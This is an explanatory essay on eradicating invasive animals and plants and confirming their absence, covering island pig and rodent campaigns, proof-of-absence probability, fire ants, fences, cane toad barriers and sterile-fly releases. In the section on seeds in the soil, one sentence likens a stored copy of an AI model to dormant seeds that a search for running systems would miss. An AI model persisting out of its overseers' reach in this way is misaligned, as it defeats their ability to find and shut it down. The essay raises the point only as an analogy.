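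It is also the best argument hunters have against a ban. Wild pigs are the second most hunted big game in the country, after white-tailed deer, and hunting them is a family tradition in much of the South. In the Texas survey, hunting and dogs accounted for 17 per cent of the hogs that landowners removed, and a ban would lose some of that unpaid work. Brunjes replies that people won't bring pigs in if they can't hunt them, and that removing pigs leaves more turkeys and deer for hunters. Her reply is convincing in Kentucky, where there are few pigs and people released them, but weaker in Texas, where all but four of the 254 counties have pigs and most of the pigs would remain even if no one released more.

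Landowners mostly object to disruption. Many lease their land to deer hunters and don't want crews on it during the season, so crews in Mississippi worked at night. Alabama offered landowners a 70 per cent rebate on traps, and Missouri lent landowners equipment to repair damaged fields, which also helped crews get onto properties that had been closed to them.

Landowners' refusals matter because crews cannot kill pigs on land they may not enter. In Alabama's target watersheds, only about 44 per cent of the land received control or was considered free of pigs. If pigs were spread evenly and crews killed every one on 44 per cent of the land, they would barely hold the population steady at a λ of 1.77.

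Lawsuits can also stop a campaign. When the US Navy began shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, the group Give Our Animals Time sued, and the navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which didn't work.

In September 2025, wildlife agencies in the south-eastern states were drafting a joint position on eradicating feral pigs, according to that month's minutes of the Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies' *Feral Swine Working Group* (2025). In the draft, the agencies keep eradication as the ultimate goal where feasible but accept that the states with the most pigs may not make it a priority.

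## Why eradication works on islands, and how anyone knows it is complete

Crews have cleared feral pigs from 24 islands that are still free of them, while the south-eastern American states debate whether eradicating theirs should be a priority. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) collected 1,550 attempts to eradicate an invasive vertebrate from a whole island, made on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. A campaign against two species on one island counts as two attempts. Of all the attempts, 88 per cent succeeded.

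That rate comes from 1,227 of the attempts, of which 1,081 succeeded and 146 failed. It excludes 156 that were planned, unfinished or awaiting confirmation, and 167 in which crews removed the species but it later returned. Counting those 167 as failures lowers the rate to 78 per cent.

| Target | Still clear | Reinvaded | Failed | Success rate | Rate if reinvasions count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
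| Rats | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | 72% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals except pigs | 150 | 4 | 13 | 92% | 90% |
| Cats | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | 82% |
| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 1 | 7 | 91% | 90% |
| Mice | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | 66% |
| Stoats, mink, mongooses and relatives | 49 | 7 | 2 | 96% | 84% |
| Pigs | 24 | 1 | 2 | 92% | 89% |
| All vertebrates | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88% | 78% |

Spatz and colleagues report that half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about 10 hectares or less, roughly 14 football pitches. For successful pig eradications, the median island size was 1,070 hectares. The paper gives no success rate by island size, but it does give a rate of 82 per cent for inhabited islands, which implies about 89 per cent for uninhabited ones.

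Nearly all the attempts came after 1950. Hunting goats and other hoofed animals accounted for most of the early growth in attempts, and poisoning rodents led to a second increase in the 1980s. In the 1990s crews began to spread the poison from the air, which let them treat larger islands. The number of attempts a year peaked in the mid-2000s, while the area treated kept rising. The success rate improved slightly from the 1980s to the mid-2000s and otherwise barely changed.

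### How the choice of islands affects the rate

The 88 per cent success rate covers only attempts that someone thought worth making, so it isn't the chance of success on an island picked at random. Daniel Simberloff, an ecologist who was not involved in the study, told Mongabay, a conservation news site, that attempts have become less frequent because agencies did the easy islands first.

Failures are also less likely than successes to be published. Spatz and colleagues searched unpublished reports and consulted experts, but they still expect to have missed some. If as many failures went unrecorded as recorded, the success rate would be 79 per cent. That would still be far above the rate of about half that Pluess and colleagues found in campaigns against insects, weeds and plant diseases. However, the species are too different for the gap to measure the advantage of islands.

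### What an island supplies

The sea makes it much easier to prevent immigration, one of the three essential criteria for eradication.

The shoreline also limits the search area, so an island crew knows from the start how much ground it has to cover, unlike the officials looking for broomrape in South Australia. The crew can then check its GPS tracks for places nobody has searched.

Finally, an island with few or no residents has few landowners who can refuse access and few people with a reason to bring the animals back. Crews can also drop poison from helicopters, which would be much harder to justify over farms and houses.

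The sea is a weaker barrier to some species than to others. Rats account for 135 of the 167 reinvasions in the table, probably because they swim and stow away on boats. Many of the islands cleared of rats are also small and close to other land.

When an island is too big to treat at once, crews divide it along natural boundaries or build their own, as they did on Santa Cruz Island. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, glaciers had split the rats into separate populations, so crews could remove one population without rats from the next moving in.

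### Pigs on Santa Cruz Island

Santa Cruz Island, off southern California, covers 24,599 hectares. Settlers brought pigs there in 1852, and within five years some had gone wild. By the 2000s the pigs were damaging Native American archaeological sites and contributing to the decline of the island fox and nine rare plants. The Nature Conservancy, a charity that owns about three-quarters of the island, and the National Park Service, which owns the rest, hired the New Zealand company Prohunt to remove the pigs.

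Macdonald and Walker (2008), two of the company's managers, explain in *A New Approach for Ungulate Eradication* that the crew planned the whole campaign to avoid making pigs wary, so that the last would be as naive as the first.

The owners had already fenced the island into five zones, using 43 km of wire mesh buried at the base. In each zone, the crew used its methods in the same order:

1. *Trapping.* The crew left walk-in traps open and dropped bait from a helicopter at the same time each evening, so pigs came to associate the sound with food. Once the traps were set, the crew shot the trapped pigs and any others nearby at dawn. This removed many of the large family groups.
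2. *Shooting from the air.* A pilot and a shooter worked through each valley in turn. If they could not kill every pig in a group, they left the whole group alone.
3. *Hunting on foot.* Four or five hunters with dogs walked in a line, 100 to 150 metres apart, and started each day where they had stopped the day before. They swept each zone twice.

Hunting lasted from April 2005 to June 2006. Traps accounted for 754 pigs, shooting from the air for 3,875 and the hunters on foot for 261. The effort for each pig rose steeply as the ground hunt went on:

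| Part of the ground hunt | Hunter-days | Pigs killed | Hunter-days per pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 593 | 211 | 2.8 |
| Second sweep | 518 | 47 | 11 |
| Return visits to likely spots | 81 | 3 | 27 |

To find pigs that the hunters had missed, the crew released sterilised pigs with radio collars, known as Judas pigs, and tracked them to see whether they joined others. The sows also had hormone implants to keep them in heat. The method usually works better with goats, but on Santa Cruz the collared pigs led the crew to 94 others, including the last ones in two of the five zones. An infrared camera was less useful because it could not detect pigs under dense bushes.

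When the Judas pigs stopped finding others, the crew left them in place as *Sentinels*. More than 70 were on the island for most of this phase, and the crew located each one every third day. Once the Sentinels had gone 5 to 11 months without a new companion, depending on the zone, the crew shot them too. The last one died in January 2007, bringing the total to 5,036 pigs.

The Santa Cruz Island campaign cost $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*. That is about $200 per hectare, or $1,000 per pig. The first round of the Texas programme cost $62 per pig, but its crews were not trying to kill every pig. The National Park Service's *Feral Pig Eradication Begins on Santa Cruz Island* reported that officials expected the campaign to cost $5 million and take two to three years.

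The contract probably helped, because Prohunt received much of its payment only when a zone was free of pigs. Unlike a trapper paid by bounty, the company gained nothing by leaving a few alive.

Macdonald and Walker were describing their own company's success, and no crew tried the methods in a different order on a similar island. The nearest comparison is Santiago Island in the Galápagos, which is more than twice as large and took 30 years to clear of pigs. Effort was low or intermittent for much of that time. Hunting then stayed intense from 1997 to 2003, even though crews were killing very few pigs, according to records in Cruz (2005).

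### Rabbits, rats and mice on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island, about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, covers 12,785 hectares, and its only residents are the staff of a research station. Sealers and other visitors introduced cats, rats, mice and rabbits in the nineteenth century. In the 1970s, researchers estimated that cats were killing 60,000 burrowing seabirds a year. The Tasmanian parks service removed the last cat in 2000.

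Rabbits then multiplied. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Managing the cost of pest eradication* puts the peak at about 150,000 in 2005, when they were stripping the island's vegetation. In 2009 Dana Bergstrom and colleagues argued that removing the cats had been the main cause, and the island became a standard example of the risk of eradicating one species at a time.

Keith Springer, who managed the later campaign against the rabbits, disagrees in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (2016). He points out that rabbits were at least as numerous in the mid-1970s, when nobody was controlling the cats, and that they had established themselves on an island that already had cats. He attributes the later rise mainly to the loss of the myxoma virus, which had suppressed the rabbits since 1978. By the early 2000s, supplies of the virus had ended,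 rabbits were showing resistance, and two decades of plant regrowth had given them plenty to eat.

His evidence shows that cats could not hold down a large rabbit population, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a small one. If the virus had made rabbits scarce, cats might have taken a large enough share to keep them scarce, much as quolls may have finished off small rabbit colonies on the Australian mainland. Loss of the virus and loss of the cats could therefore both have contributed, and rabbit counts alone can't separate their effects because the two losses happened at nearly the same time.

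The governments of Australia and Tasmania committed A$24.7 million in 2007 to remove rabbits, rats and mice together, because the same poisoned bait kills all three. Before planning began, the largest island cleared of ship rats was 1,000 hectares, and the largest cleared of mice was 800.

The first attempt failed because of the weather. A ship was unavailable, so Springer's team arrived late in May 2010, and low cloud and wind then grounded the helicopters for three weeks at a stretch. By late July the team had baited only about 8 per cent of the island. It gave up because wildlife would soon return for the spring, and more animals would eat the bait.

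The bait had already killed seabirds, directly or when they fed on poisoned carcasses. Before trying again, the team released a different rabbit virus in February 2011 on 200 kg of grated carrot. It killed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the rabbits, and their bodies had time to decay before the team spread more bait. Crews found 0.11 carcasses per baited hectare in 2011, down from 0.93 in 2010, even though they searched harder.

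Four helicopters covered the whole island with bait twice by 20 June 2011, and a third drop treated the places with the most rabbits or the best rat habitat. Hunters with dogs began work in August. A survival rate of one in a thousand would have left 150 rabbits from a population of 150,000. Crews found and killed only 13, the last of them a litter of four young in November. They also found signs of at least three others that they never located.

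The search lasted more than two years. Hunters walked more than 92,000 km, making about two full sweeps of the island a year. To detect rats and mice, the team set out chew sticks, wax tags and tunnels that record footprints, and brought in three dogs trained to find rodents. The team left in March 2014, and the parks service declared success the next month. ACAP's *The Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project gets formally assessed* reports that an official evaluation called the project a "great result". The evaluation also noted the deaths of birds such as northern giant petrels, whose numbers were expected to recover.

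The Macquarie eradication cost about A$1,900 per hectare, several times as much as Santa Cruz even after currency conversion, because the island was more remote, the failed season added expense, and rodents leave less room for error. Hunters can pursue a pig they have seen, but a bait drop has to put poison within reach of every rat and mouse on the island, and each one has to eat it.

### Survivors on Henderson and Gough

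Henderson Island, an uninhabited coral island of 43 square km in the South Pacific, had tens of thousands of Pacific rats. Helicopters spread poisoned bait across it in August 2011, and almost all the rats died. In March 2012 visitors saw a live rat, and the population later recovered.

Geneticists compared rats from before and after the bait drop with rats from other Pacific islands. The later rats descended from Henderson's own population, which rules out a new arrival by boat. The researchers estimated from the loss of genetic variety that about 60 to 80 rats had survived. The survivors' descendants were not resistant to the poison. More likely, some rats ignored the bait because fruit was plentiful that year. Some may also have been too young to leave the nest until the bait had gone.

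On Gough Island, a British territory in the South Atlantic, mice eat seabird chicks alive, including those of the Tristan albatross. A team led by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds dropped poison bait there in the winter of 2021 to eradicate them. A camera recorded a mouse that December, and more sightings followed. Reviewers could not attribute the failure to any one cause. Introduced slugs may have eaten so much bait in the lowlands that some mice never got a lethal dose. Mice are generally hard to eradicate, partly because each one may use so little ground that a small gap in the bait can let it survive.

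A nearly perfect operation can still fail when there are many animals. Suppose an island has N animals, each with the same small, independent chance q of surviving. The chance that none survives is (1 − q)^N, or about e^(−Nq).

If each rat has a one in 100,000 chance of surviving, an island with 300 rats has a 99.7 per cent chance of losing them all, but an island with 100,000 has only a 37 per cent chance. To raise that to 95 per cent, the crew would have to reduce each rat's chance of survival to about one in two million. The true odds of eradication are a little better, because a lone survivor can't rebuild the population unless it is a pregnant female. But one rat's survival is rarely independent of another's, since a patch without bait or a good crop of fruit can save dozens at once.

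### Muskrats, coypu and the mainland

Trappers have cleared some species from areas much larger than any of these islands. Muskrats, North American rodents that burrow into river banks, escaped from British fur farms around 1930. By the end of that decade, trappers had eradicated five populations in Britain and Ireland, covering 5,219 square km. Coypu, large South American rodents that also escaped from fur farms, spread through the wetlands of eastern England until trappers eradicated them in the 1980s from an area of 19,210 square km, about 150 times the size of Macquarie.

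These areas include all the ground where people saw or trapped the animals, but both species live near water, so trappers could concentrate on rivers, ditches and marshes. Surrounding farmland confined the animals to islands of suitable habitat. Britain is also an island, so once the fur farms had closed, no more muskrats or coypu could arrive over land.

The coypu campaign also countered the trappers' incentive to prolong the work, since eradication would end their jobs. Officials promised them a large bonus for finishing within a set period.

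These cases are exceptions. An attempt to eradicate American mink from Britain, similar in scale to the coypu campaign, failed. Mink travel widely and came from many sources. The attempt left few published records, so the literature on mainland eradication covers the coypu much more than the mink.

In 2016 the New Zealand government launched Predator Free 2050, a programme that aims to remove rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country by 2050. The country covers about 14 times the area of the coypu campaign and includes cities, farms and mountains. Spatz and colleagues report that New Zealanders have already cleared invasive vertebrates from more than 100 islands and are now turning to larger, inhabited islands and the mainland.

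In late 2026, ten years into the programme, all the target species remain on the mainland. Local projects have removed some predators from areas such as Wellington's Miramar Peninsula, but they have to keep watching for new arrivals. In 2025 the government decided to close Predator Free 2050 Limited, the state-owned company that funded large projects and research, and move its work to the Department of Conservation. Later that year the government added feral cats to the target list.

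The programme also aimed to find, by 2025, a scientific breakthrough that could eradicate at least one of the predators from the mainland, but no such tool is in use. The Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* lists assessing feasibility as the first phase of an eradication, followed by planning. New Zealand set its national goal before anyone had shown that existing methods could achieve it.

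### Proof of absence

However many traps are empty, some rats may remain, and finding even one proves that the eradication has failed. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end*, a paper based on Santa Cruz, uses the term "Lazarus effect" in discussing this uncertainty, after the biblical man who returns from the dead.

Agencies have traditionally declared an eradication complete after a fixed period without a detection, often two years for animals and three to five for weeds. Waiting helps because survivors breed and become easier to find. Two rats whose numbers grow tenfold each year would become 200 in two years. But a fixed period doesn't account for how hard anyone searched or how likely the eradication was to work.

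*Proof of absence* methods replace the waiting period with a probability. Let p be the chance that animals remain when the searching begins, and let d be the chance that one survey detects them if they do. After n surveys that find nothing, the chance that animals remain is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [1 − p + p(1 − d)ⁿ]

The numerator is the chance that animals remain and every survey misses them. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no animals remain.

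Suppose the chance that animals remain before the surveys (p) is 0.5, the chance that a survey detects them if they do (d) is 0.3, and the crew carries out ten surveys. Out of 1,000 such islands, 500 would still have animals. Each survey misses them 70 per cent of the time, so all ten would miss them on 0.7¹⁰ × 500, or about 14 islands. The surveys would also find nothing on the 500 clear islands. Animals would therefore remain on about 14 of the 514 islands where the surveys found nothing, or about 3 per cent.

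The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Chance animals remain before searching (p) | Chance each survey detects them (d) | After 5 empty surveys | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 30% | 14% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 37% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 0.7% |

A team that spread its bait evenly can justify a low p and needs fewer surveys than one that left gaps. To estimate d, researchers can test a method on animals whose locations they know. On Santa Cruz, the crew put cameras in areas used by GPS-collared Sentinel pigs and recorded which pigs turned up. In one zone with 11 collared pigs, baited cameras recorded 13 visits in 20 days.

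The formula assumes that each survey is an independent chance to find the animals. That assumption can be badly wrong if some survivors avoid the survey method altogether. Suppose p is still 0.5 and the average detection rate is still 30 per cent, but on a quarter of the islands with survivors, the animals never go near the cameras. On the rest, each survey has a 40 per cent chance of detecting them. After ten empty surveys, the chance that animals remain is 20 per cent instead of 3 per cent. More camera surveys can't reduce it below 20 per cent, but a few searches with dogs might.

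*Quantifying eradication success* (Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison, 2009) examines how to tell whether any pigs remained on Santa Cruz. Landcare Research, which designed the checks there, used hunting records and the Sentinels' movements to work out where a pig could have escaped notice. It recommended further searches of 31 to 48 per cent of each zone.

Prohunt thought this was backwards. The Sentinels had avoided those areas because they were poor habitat, so a surviving pig would probably avoid them too. Searching neglected ground fills gaps in coverage, but confidence increases most when crews search where a survivor is most likely to be, given the searching already done. The crew searched both kinds of area and found nothing. Two aerial surveys of the whole island also found no fresh signs of pigs, and all six visitor reports turned out to have other causes.

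The crew also stored blood and tissue from about 250 pigs. If a pig later appears on the island, a genetic comparison could show whether the crew missed its ancestors or someone brought it from the mainland.

A large programme that clears one zone at a time has to be surer of each zone than of the whole area. Suppose an agency declares each of ten zones clear when it is exactly 95 per cent sure. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten are clear is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole area, the agency would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure of every zone. The standard would be higher still for a national programme like New Zealand's, which would have far more than ten zones. An agency can get closer to the required certainty by continuing cheap surveillance, such as following up public sightings, after the main crew has moved on.

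### When to stop looking

A threshold such as 95 per cent is easy to explain but arbitrary. It allows one false declaration in 20 whether the survivors would ruin a seabird colony or eat some grass. In 2006 Tracey Regan and colleagues proposed choosing the stopping point that minimises the combined expected cost of searching and of wrongly declaring success.

Another survey is worth doing if its chance of finding survivors, multiplied by the money saved by finding them now, exceeds the cost of the survey. Suppose each survey costs $30,000, and that p is 0.5 and d is 0.3, as before.

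| Extra cost of missing survivors | Stop after this many empty surveys | Chance that animals remain |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 4 | 19% |
| $5 million | 11 | 2% |
| $50 million | 18 | 0.2% |

If a mistake would do ten times as much harm, the agency should do only about seven more surveys. The hardest figure to estimate is that harm, which may include the loss of a native species or of public support for the next campaign. An agency that can't put a number on it may prefer a high fixed threshold, but can still use the table to see how much harm a given threshold implies.

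### Seeds in the soil

Plants complicate both the formula and the stopping rule because their seeds can lie dormant. A survey can detect every plant above ground and still almost certainly miss the seeds. Three years without a plant, the standard in the Californian weed records, is good evidence of eradication if the species' seeds die within a year, but weak evidence if they last for decades. A stored copy of an AI model would pose a similar problem, since a search for running systems would not find it.

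Suppose a field contains a million seeds, and half of the remaining seeds die or germinate each year. The expected number falls to about one after 20 years. If crews miss a single plant and it drops 1,000 seeds in the final year, the expected number will take roughly ten more years to fall to about one again. Crews therefore have to visit often enough to remove each plant before it sets seed, and the waiting period should start from the last time a plant set seed.

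Regan and colleagues applied their rule to the 39-year bitterweed campaign in Queensland. They concluded that officials had cautiously kept looking for longer than costs alone would justify.

### Tasmania's foxes

Proof of absence usually starts with a population that everyone agrees was there, but in Tasmania people disagreed about whether there had ever been a fox population. Foxes are common on the Australian mainland, where they have helped wipe out several small native mammals that survive in Tasmania. In 2001 the state government received reports that people had smuggled in fox cubs and released them. It set up a task force the next year and later expanded it into a full eradication programme, which laid poisoned baits over large areas. The programme had cost roughly A$50 million by the time it wound down in 2013 and 2014.

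The evidence for foxes included sightings, a few carcasses and DNA from droppings. Researchers who supported the programme concluded from the DNA that foxes were widespread. Critics replied that hoaxers could have planted the carcasses, that the DNA tests could have produced false positives, and that the programme's staff never caught or shot a live fox.

The formula above assumes that surveys never report an animal that isn't there. This is reasonable when the evidence is a trapped pig, but not when it comes from thousands of laboratory tests. In Tasmania, about 60 of some 10,000 droppings tested positive for fox DNA. A false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent would produce about 60 positives even if the island had no foxes. The true error rate may have been much lower, but when positives are this rare, even those from a very accurate test need support from other evidence, such as repeated detections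 of the same animal or a camera photograph.

No confirmed evidence of a fox has turned up since 2011. Supporters can argue that the baits killed a small population before it could establish itself, while critics can argue that there were no foxes to kill. The lack of evidence since then fits both accounts, so it can't show which is right.

The spending could have been reasonable even if foxes were probably absent. If there was a one in ten chance that foxes were present and that baiting would remove them, it was worth spending A$50 million to avoid more than A$500 million of harm. That argument was stronger in 2002, when a breeding population might have been only a year old, than after a decade in which the programme's hunters had failed to catch a fox.

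## What permanent management consists of

Tasmania wound down its fox eradication programme after years without catching a fox. Ending such a programme is harder when the pest is clearly still present, because the agency then commits itself to managing the pest permanently.

### Fire ants in Brisbane

Red imported fire ants come from South America, sting in large numbers and can cause fatal allergic reactions. Officials found them in Brisbane in 2001, at the port and in a western suburb. A chronology by the National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2023) records that a scientific review in 2002 found remarkable progress and recommended funding eradication until 2004. The review suggested switching to containment if ants remained after that. Ants did remain, but as of late 2026 the programme still aims to eradicate them, now by 2032.

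Australian governments had invested A$367 million in eradicating red imported fire ants by 2017, when they committed another A$411.4 million to a ten-year plan. *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review* (Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin, 2021) assessed that plan after four years. The programme had mapped the ants' estimated extent in 2015, but large-scale baiting began in earnest only in 2018, when ants were already living beyond the planned boundary. The control area grew from 480,000 hectares in 2017 to 750,000 in 2021. The reviewers concluded that the programme could neither eradicate nor contain the ants within its budget.

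The programme had still slowed the ants. They were spreading about 5 km a year around Brisbane, compared with at least 48 km a year in the United States and 80 km in China. Climate and traffic differ between the three countries, so baiting may not account for the whole gap, but a campaign that is failing to eradicate a species can evidently still partly contain it.

The reviewers gave rough annual costs for three options:

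| Option | National programme | Queensland government and others | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate by 2032 | A$200–300 million | A$100–250 million | No fire ants |
| Contain and suppress | A$150–250 million | A$150–350 million or more | Ants confined to south-east Queensland |
| Wind down | – | Damage of up to A$2 billion | Ants spread nationwide |

On these estimates, trying to eradicate the ants costs about as much each year as containing them, and spending on eradication might eventually end. Even a small chance of success would then justify the attempt, provided that an eradication programme protects the boundary as well as a containment programme would. The ten-year plan did not protect it that well. Crews worked eastwards across farmland and left greater Brisbane for later, while ants spread past the western and southern edges. Public reports of ants doubled in two years,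 to 7,000 in the first half of 2021.

In 2023 governments chose eradication again but funded it below the level the reviewers had advised. They committed A$593 million over four years, about A$148 million a year, which is slightly below the bottom of the range for containment. Queensland pays for some extra suppression separately. The Point's *Australia has already run the experiment of underfunding fire ant eradication* (2026), an opinion piece from a think tank, argues that underfunding has failed once. The record is consistent with that, but it can't show that a full budget would have succeeded.

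The programme was limited by more than money. The *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026), by the engineering consultancy GHD, reports that the programme spent A$227.5 million of the A$276 million planned for its first two years. In 2024–25 it spent its whole treatment budget but treated only 71 per cent of the target area, so each hectare cost about A$155 instead of A$109. GHD rated the programme "Amber", meaning that success appears feasible but significant problems need attention.

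According to GHD, a National Management Group of federal, state and territory officials decides whether eradication should continue, with advice from a technical committee. If a "risk trigger" shows that eradication is no longer technically feasible, a planning group will draw up options for containment or long-term management. However, GHD found that the triggers needed clearer thresholds. The committee that gives independent advice on risk was supposed to meet every quarter, but it had met formally only twice since April 2024.

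GHD describes the goal of eradicating fire ants by 2032 as achievable, but its terms of reference excluded technical feasibility, costs and benefits, and any alternative, so it could not recommend stopping. A Senate inquiry had also taken this goal as given. According to HMA Australia's *Fire ants must be eradicated says federal government report*, the senators wanted an urgent review to ensure eradication by 2032.

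The people involved have reasons to put off deciding whether to abandon eradication. Most of the people GHD consulted preferred it to long-term management, and under the 2021 estimates a switch to containment could move costs from the national programme to Queensland. Officials would also have to admit that a programme they had funded for decades had failed. Delay is also defensible, because stopping too late loses money but stopping too early may let the ants spread beyond any chance of recovery. A deadline such as 2004 or 2032 doesn't resolve this unless governments agree beforehand what evidence would make them stop.

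Queensland's Minister for Primary Industries claims that extra aerial baiting has cut ant numbers by an average of 86 per cent in some of the most heavily infested areas. But if the survivors doubled every year, the ants there would return to their earlier numbers in less than three years.

Fire ants also keep arriving elsewhere. The Queenslander's *‘Super pest’ fire ant nest found in logistics warehouse* (2026) reported a nest that October. In November, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026), inspectors in western Sydney found the first colony in New South Wales with several queens, a type that is harder to remove. It may have been there for a year. Experts think it came from a different source than a nest found nearby in October, and the state's agriculture minister suspects it was imported from overseas, which a boundary around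 Brisbane can't prevent.

### Rabbit-proof fences

Western Australia began building its No. 1 Rabbit-Proof Fence in 1901 to stop rabbits spreading from the east. By 1907 the fence ran 1,833 km, from the south coast to the north-west coast, but rabbits had already turned up west of it in 1902. The state added two more fences, bringing the total to about 3,250 km, and rabbits got past those too.

Even a fence finished in time would have been hard to keep intact. Floods washed out sections, sand drifted against the wire, larger animals broke it and people left gates open. Riders patrolled the line, but each had a long stretch to repair.

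A longer fence is more likely to have a gap somewhere, even if each kilometre is equally sound. Suppose each kilometre has a 99.9 per cent chance of going a year without a gap, and gaps occur independently. A 43 km fence, the length used in the Santa Cruz pig campaign, has a 96 per cent chance of staying intact for the year. A fence of 1,833 km has a 16 per cent chance. To raise that to 95 per cent, the riders would have to cut the yearly risk for each kilometre from one in 1,000 to about one in 36,000.

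A fence with gaps can still work if someone quickly kills the animals that get through. In south-east Queensland, a local rabbit board still maintains more than 500 km of fence, and the country behind it has remained largely free of rabbits. The board's staff also look for rabbits inside the fence and destroy their burrows, and Queensland bans keeping rabbits as pets. In Western Australia, rabbits were already breeding behind the first fence. The state now uses part of the old fence system to keep out emus and wild dogs.

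### A barrier without water

The planned barrier against cane toads in Western Australia would remove water from their path. A strip of cattle country south of Broome lies between the Great Sandy Desert and the sea. It has little natural surface water in the dry season, but cattle stations pump groundwater into tanks, dams and troughs. Toads lose water through their skin and can't survive long without a place to soak.

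Daniel Florance and colleagues tested the principle in the Northern Territory by putting toad-proof fences around dams. Many toads died trying to reach the water, and toad numbers at those dams stayed low for another year. In 2013 Reid Tingley and colleagues modelled how toads spread from one water point to the next. They found that closing about 100 artificial water points in the right place could stop the invasion and keep toads out of about 268,000 square km.

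A station can close a water point to toads and keep its cattle by replacing an open dam with a sealed tank and a trough that toads can't climb into. Darren Southwell and colleagues later estimated that a barrier would cost about A$4.5 million over 50 years. The current effort, which the mining company Rio Tinto is backing, costs $20 million. That is still cheap compared with the fire ant programme, mainly because the desert itself stops the toads where there is no water.

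The dry zone must be wider than the distance toads can travel in one wet season, when they can find water almost anywhere. At the front's recent speed, 50 km would be too narrow. A cyclone could leave pools that last for months, a new irrigation scheme could bring water into the zone, and a truck could carry toads across it. Someone will therefore have to inspect the water points and search for toads beyond them for as long as the barrier is needed.

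Toads at the front have evolved to spread faster, so Ben Phillips and colleagues have proposed strengthening the barrier by moving slower toads from eastern Queensland to the land just ahead of it. When the front arrived, its toads would breed with the slower ones and compete with them, and fewer of their offspring would travel far enough to cross the barrier. This made barriers more effective in computer simulations, but it requires releasing toads into country that doesn't yet have them.

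In late 2026 the barrier was still a plan, and nobody has tested one at this scale. As with the rabbit fence, much depends on finishing it before the animals arrive.

### The sterile-fly barrier against screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, wildlife, pets and occasionally people. It is native to the Americas, not an introduced species, so its recent return to the United States is useful here only as a test of a barrier.

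The barrier consists of sterile flies. Factories breed screwworms, sterilise them with radiation and release them from aircraft. A wild female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, she leaves no offspring. Suppose there are W wild males and the same number of wild females, S sterile males compete with the wild ones on equal terms, and the wild population would otherwise multiply by R each generation. The next generation of females then numbers

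R × W × W / (W + S)

The last part, W / (W + S), is the share of matings that are fertile. The population shrinks if S is greater than (R − 1) × W. If R is 5, this requires more than four sterile males for every wild one.

The table starts with a million wild females and an R of 5. In the first case, aircraft release 9 million sterile males each generation. In the second, the same factories must cover three times the area, which leaves 3 million for this population.

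| Generation | Wild females, 9 million sterile males | Wild females, 3 million sterile males |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

Sterile flies become more effective as wild flies become scarce, whereas pigs become harder to hunt as their numbers fall. The releases act like a strong Allee effect, in which the wild population collapses if it falls below a threshold. Spreading the same number of sterile flies over more territory lowers that threshold, and a wild population above it can keep growing.

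The United States eliminated screwworm in the 1960s. Over the next four decades, it worked with its neighbours to push the fly south to eastern Panama, where the land is narrow enough that a modest supply of sterile flies could stop it from spreading back north. A Mexican factory that could produce about 500 million sterile flies a week closed in 2012 because it was no longer needed to maintain this shorter barrier. In 2023 cases surged in Panama and the fly reached Costa Rica, and by late 2024 it was in Mexico. Illegal cattle movements probably helped, since a truck can carry an infested animal much further than a fly can travel.

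In June 2026, *Screwworm is in Texas. Here is what to know* (Simpson and Garcia, 2026) reported the first confirmed screwworm case in South Texas in 60 years. Later that month, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported that politicians in both parties agreed the country was producing far too few sterile flies.

An agency that judges a barrier against screwworm by the number of cases has to allow for the weather. Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) reports only four new infestations in August and three in September. The response seemed to be working, but Sonja Swiger, a Texas entomologist, thinks the summer was too hot and dry for the fly. The total was 51 cases in late September, according to Vet Times' *Coalition issues US$270k funding for screwworm research* (2026). It was 79 at the start of November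 and 130 by 12 November, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases rise to 130* (2026).

By the end of November the fly had spread across parts of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The factories in Panama and Mexico were producing about 200 million sterile flies a week, which wasn't enough for the whole area. When the US Department of Agriculture moved releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas, although the shift may not have caused them. A new factory in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027. The department aims to reach 500 million flies a week by that summer, roughly the capacity the earlier Mexican factory had before it closed.

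### Myxoma virus

A barrier is little use once a species is widespread, as rabbits were across most of southern Australia by 1950. That year the agency now called CSIRO released myxoma virus, which causes only mild disease in its natural hosts, South American wild rabbits. The first trials in the Murray Valley seemed to fail. Then a wet summer brought swarms of mosquitoes, which carried the virus along the rivers and across the south-east.

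The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. By common estimates, the national rabbit population fell from about 600 million to 100 million within two years. But weaker strains soon replaced the original. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected viruses from the field, injected them into laboratory rabbits that had no resistance, and sorted the strains into five grades by how often and how quickly the rabbits died.

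| Grade | Rabbits killed | Average survival | Share of samples, 1950–51 | 1952–55 | 1964–66 | 1975–81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Over 99% | Up to 13 days | 100% | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| II | 95–99% | 14–16 days | 0% | 20% | Under 1% | 3% |
| III | 70–95% | 17–28 days | 0% | 53% | 64% | 67% |
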